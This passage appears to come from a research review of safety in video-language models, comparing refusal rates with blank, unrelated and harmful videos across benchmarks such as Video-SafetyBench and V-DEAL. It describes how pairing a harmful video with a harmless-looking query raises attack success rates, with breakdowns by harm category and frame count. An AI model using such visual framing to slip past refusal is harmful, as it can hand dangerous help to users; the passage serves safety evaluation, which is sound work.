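| LongVA-7B | 74% | 10% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 74% | 77% |
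| LLaVA-Video-72B | 69% | 7% |
| Oryx-34B | 67% | 18% |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 67% | 24% |
| Long-LLaVA-7B | 65% | 25% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 51% | 33% |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 50% | 3% |
| LiveCC-7B | 50% | 27% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 45% | 37% |
| ShareGPT4Video-8B | 44% | 37% |
| Oryx1.5-7B | 43% | 44% |
| Video-ChatGPT-7B | 39% | 59% |

The closed models refused 91% of the prompts on average, and the open ones refused 64%. Wang and colleagues conclude that adding video hardly affects the safety of closed models but can make some open ones less safe.

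The figures for the closed models support this fairly well, even without a text-only run. Claude 4 Sonnet refused 96% of the prompts with the blank video, so the video can't have lowered its refusal rate by more than 4 points. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the largest possible drop is 16 points. The test can't detect an increase in refusal, though, and some closed models refuse more when a blank image is attached.

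For the open models, the same reasoning barely narrows the range of possible refusal loss. LLaVA-Video-7B refused 51% of the prompts, so the gap from its backbone could be as large as 49 points, or zero if the backbone also refused 51%. The backbone is a Qwen2 model, according to LLaVA-Video-7B's full name, and researchers could run it on the same 100 prompts in minutes.

One pair in the table comes closer to isolating the effect of a single training step. Judging by its full name, LongVA-7B-TPO, TPO-7B is LongVA-7B with further training on preferences about video. TPO-7B refused 77% of the prompts and LongVA-7B refused 74%, so there is no sign that this training weakened refusal. But with only 100 prompts, the margin of error on the difference is about 12 points either way.

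The refusal rates are rough because the list of refusal phrases includes "please note" and even single words such as "public" and "unknown", which ordinary answers often contain. LLaVA-OneVision-72B supposedly refused 74 of the 100 prompts and gave harmful answers to 77, so at least 51 answers must have counted as both. VideoLLaMA3-7B refused half of the prompts and gave harmful answers to three, so at least 47 answers counted as neither.

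Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 92% of requests with a blank video, compared with 85% with a blank image in Li and colleagues' test. The two tests used different requests and judges, but their results don't suggest that a blank video reduces this model's refusals more than a blank image does.

### Does it matter what the video shows?

Wang and colleagues also tested 80 highly toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that tend to lead language models into offensive language. They paired each prompt with a blank video, an unrelated video and a related video. One column of their results is headed "Text", but their description of the method shows that it used the blank video, so this test has no text-only measurement either.

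The reported composite score is the average of the refusal rate, the judge's score and a score from Perspective, a Google service that detects toxic language. A higher score is safer. The table gives simple means for the 21 models with results.

| Models | Blank video | Unrelated video | Related video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 closed | 76.2 | 81.5 | 79.4 |
| 16 open | 68.9 | 71.0 | 57.0 |

Replacing the blank video with an unrelated one raised the score in 11 of the 16 open models. A related video lowered it in 13, and the largest drop was from 74.8 to 35.4 in Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Among open models, then, a related video made far more difference than the choice between a blank and an unrelated one. LLaVA-1.5 showed much the same pattern in tests with still images.

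The composite score makes it hard to tell how much of the drop comes from lost refusal. A model that refused just as often would still score lower if seeing the subject of a toxic text in the video made it continue the text in cruder language.

### The same harmful requests with and without a harmful video

*V-DEAL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) includes the text-only measurement that the blank-video test lacks. It uses 5,020 examples from three safety benchmarks, including Video-SafetyBench and the video part of *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), a benchmark that covers 24 variations of text, image, video and audio input. Each example has an openly harmful query and a harmless-looking one. Six open models received each query both as text alone and with eight frames sampled from a harmful video. GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer as harmful, as a refusal or as safe.

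These are the results for the openly harmful queries, with the drop in percentage points.

| Model | Refused, text only | Refused, harmful video | Drop | Harmful answers, text → video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 83.0% | 56.0% | 27.0 | 10.5% → 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.0% | 61.9% | 15.1 | 14.5% → 27.4% |
| InternVideo2.5-8B | 81.5% | 53.8% | 27.7 | 9.6% → 34.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 82.7% | 53.1% | 29.6 | 9.0% → 35.7% |
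| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 64.9% | 69.5% | −4.6 | 24.7% → 20.2% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 73.2% | 24.0% | 49.2 | 16.9% → 64.2% |

Five of the six models refused less with the video, and with thousands of examples, chance can't explain the drops. MiniCPM-o-4.5 refused slightly more, even though MiniCPM-V-4.5, from the same model family, lost more refusal than any other model.

The text-only column is measurement B. The video column is not C, because the videos show something harmful that fits the request. If R is the refusal rate with the harmful video, then

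B − R = (B − C) + (C − R)

B − C is the attachment gap for a blank video, and C − R is the further loss caused by what the video shows. Zhang and colleagues measured only the sum of the two, B − R. The blank-video test measured C, but it used different requests and a different judge, so subtracting its figures from theirs would be meaningless.

Li and colleagues found that a blank image lowered InternVL3.5-8B's refusal of harmful requests by 1.1 points, whereas the harmful videos lowered it by 29.6. Unless eight blank frames lower refusal much more than one blank image does, most of the 29.6-point drop must come from the videos' content or from differences between the two sets of requests.

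For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a harmful video lowered refusal about as much as a harmful picture. The picture lowered it by 13.8 points in Li and colleagues' test, compared with 15.1 for the video. In z-scores, the picture had a slightly larger effect, at 0.6 against 0.4. The six video models lost an average of 24 points, less than the 28 to 55 points that LLaVA-1.5-7B lost to a blank image on HADES and VLSafe.

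### Harmless-looking questions about harmful videos

Video-SafetyBench contains 1,132 computer-generated ten-second videos. Liu and colleagues paired each video with two queries, one openly harmful and one that relies on the video to supply the harmful content. If the first names an explosive, for example, the second refers to "the device shown in the video". They tested 24 models, the most of any of the three benchmarks, with 16 frames per video. All the videos match their queries and there is no text-only run, so the benchmark doesn't measure A, B or C.

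The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rates the harmfulness of an answer from 1 to 5. Instead of taking its single most likely rating, Liu and colleagues used the average of all five, weighted by the probability p(k) that the judge gives each rating k:

RJScore = 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + 3·p(3) + 4·p(4) + 5·p(5)

An attack counts as successful if the score is above 2.85, the threshold that agreed best with human labels (91% agreement). Keyword matching did much worse on the same answers, counting 46% of those that people considered harmless as successful attacks.

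The average attack success rate (ASR) was 39.1% for openly harmful queries and 67.2% for harmless-looking ones, and every model had a higher ASR on the harmless-looking queries. LLaVA-Video-7B had the highest ASR on openly harmful queries, at 77.7%, compared with 67.0% for the 72B version. The 7B model also refused less than the 72B model in the blank-video test.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the models inherit strong safety on text from their backbones but are only weakly trained to refuse when the harm is in the visual input. That is plausible, but the 28-point difference does not measure lost refusal, because a backbone given the harmless-looking query as text would have had nothing to refuse.

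Still images produce a similar pattern. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* reports that neutral wording lowered refusal on HADES in every model tested. Nine of the ten models Li and colleagues tested refused less than 26% of the time when harmful pictures came with harmless-looking queries. In *V-DEAL*, refusal ranged from 2.9% to 19.8% for harmful videos with harmless-looking queries.

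The text-only results for the harmless-looking queries in *V-DEAL* are misleading. Without a video, Qwen2-VL-7B refused 91.3% of them, compared with 83.0% of the openly harmful queries. It probably refused the harmless-looking ones because there was no video to look at. With the video, refusal fell to 13.8%, but most of that 77-point drop probably has nothing to do with safety. By contrast, in Li and colleagues' tests, refusal of harmless queries with no image stayed below 7% for nine of the ten models.

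### Which subjects are weakest?

The next table shows the average ASR across the 24 models for eight of Video-SafetyBench's 13 categories. Most of the averages for harmless-looking queries are calculated from the results for individual models.

| Category | Openly harmful query | Harmless-looking query | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crimes | 24.0% | 69.4% | 45.4 |
| Privacy | 37.9% | 79.9% | 42.0 |
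| Indiscriminate weapons | 41.7% | 71.5% | 29.8 |
| Violent crimes | 17.4% | 46.7% | 29.3 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 27.2% | 55.2% | 28.0 |
| Hate | 28.6% | 50.2% | 21.6 |
| Specialised advice | 73.7% | 80.2% | 6.5 |
| Defamation | 67.3% | 72.8% | 5.5 |

Models answered openly harmful queries most often when the queries asked for legal, medical or financial advice. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose overall attack success rate (ASR) on openly harmful queries was 7.9%, reached 58.3% in this category. Liu and colleagues note that models often don't treat such advice as restricted. The language models underlying these video assistants may well have answered these questions too, so a high ASR here doesn't mean that video training removed much refusal.

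Moving the harm into the video made the most difference for non-violent crimes and privacy, and the least for advice and defamation, where the models already answered most queries. Running the openly harmful queries as text only, on both the assistants and the language models they are built from, would show whether any category loses more refusal than the others.

### Do the models recognise what the video shows?

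Zhang and colleagues asked the six models about the harmful intent in 300 of the videos. About 90% of the answers at least partly matched the reference description, so poor understanding of the videos can't explain most of the harmful answers.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for a sign of refusal in the models' hidden states. Much as Wei and colleagues did for images, they calculated a direction at each layer. This one runs from the average hidden state for all other answers to the average for refusals. A request's refusal score is its position along this direction, averaged over the four layers that best separated refusals from other answers. In all six models, harmful text on its own scored higher than a harmful video with a harmless-looking query. They conclude that harmful video activates the tendency to refuse less strongly than harmful text does.

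When a harmful video was added to openly harmful text, the score moved in the same direction as the refusal rate in five models, including MiniCPM-o-4.5, where both rose. The exception was InternVL3.5-8B, whose average score rose from 3.7 to 30.2 while its refusal rate fell by 30 points. For that model at least, the score does not measure everything that determines whether it refuses.

Zhang and colleagues reduced the average attack success rate for harmless-looking queries from 48.3% to 0.8% by prompting the models to summarise the visual evidence and consider it together with the text before deciding how to respond. With this prompt, five models mostly refused, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B mostly gave safe answers. The test used harmful videos, so a prompt that made the models refuse almost any video would have done equally well.

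### Do more frames weaken refusal?

Liu and colleagues tested four large models with 1 to 64 video frames. With openly harmful queries, LLaVA-Video-72B's attack success rate (ASR) rose from 52.0% with one frame to 72.0% with 64. With harmless-looking queries, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's rose from 66.9% to 77.2%. They report that video led to an average ASR 8.6% higher than still images did.

A single frame was enough for most of the harmful answers, and most of the increase from adding frames came early. LLaVA-Video-72B's ASR rose 15 points with the first 15 extra frames, reaching 67.0% at the default 16, and only 5 more points with the next 48. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gained 7.1 points and then 3.2 over the same ranges. Liu and colleagues describe Qwen2.5-VL-72B's increase as nearly linear, but it gained less per added frame after the first 16.

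More frames give the model more non-text input but also show it more of the harmful action, so the test can't separate these two effects. More visual input may not weaken refusal by itself, since larger blank images, which add more tokens, made Qwen3-VL-8B refuse borderline questions more often. Researchers could repeat the frame test with blank frames, or with one frame copied 64 times. If the ASR still rose, the amount of visual input would be weakening refusal by itself.
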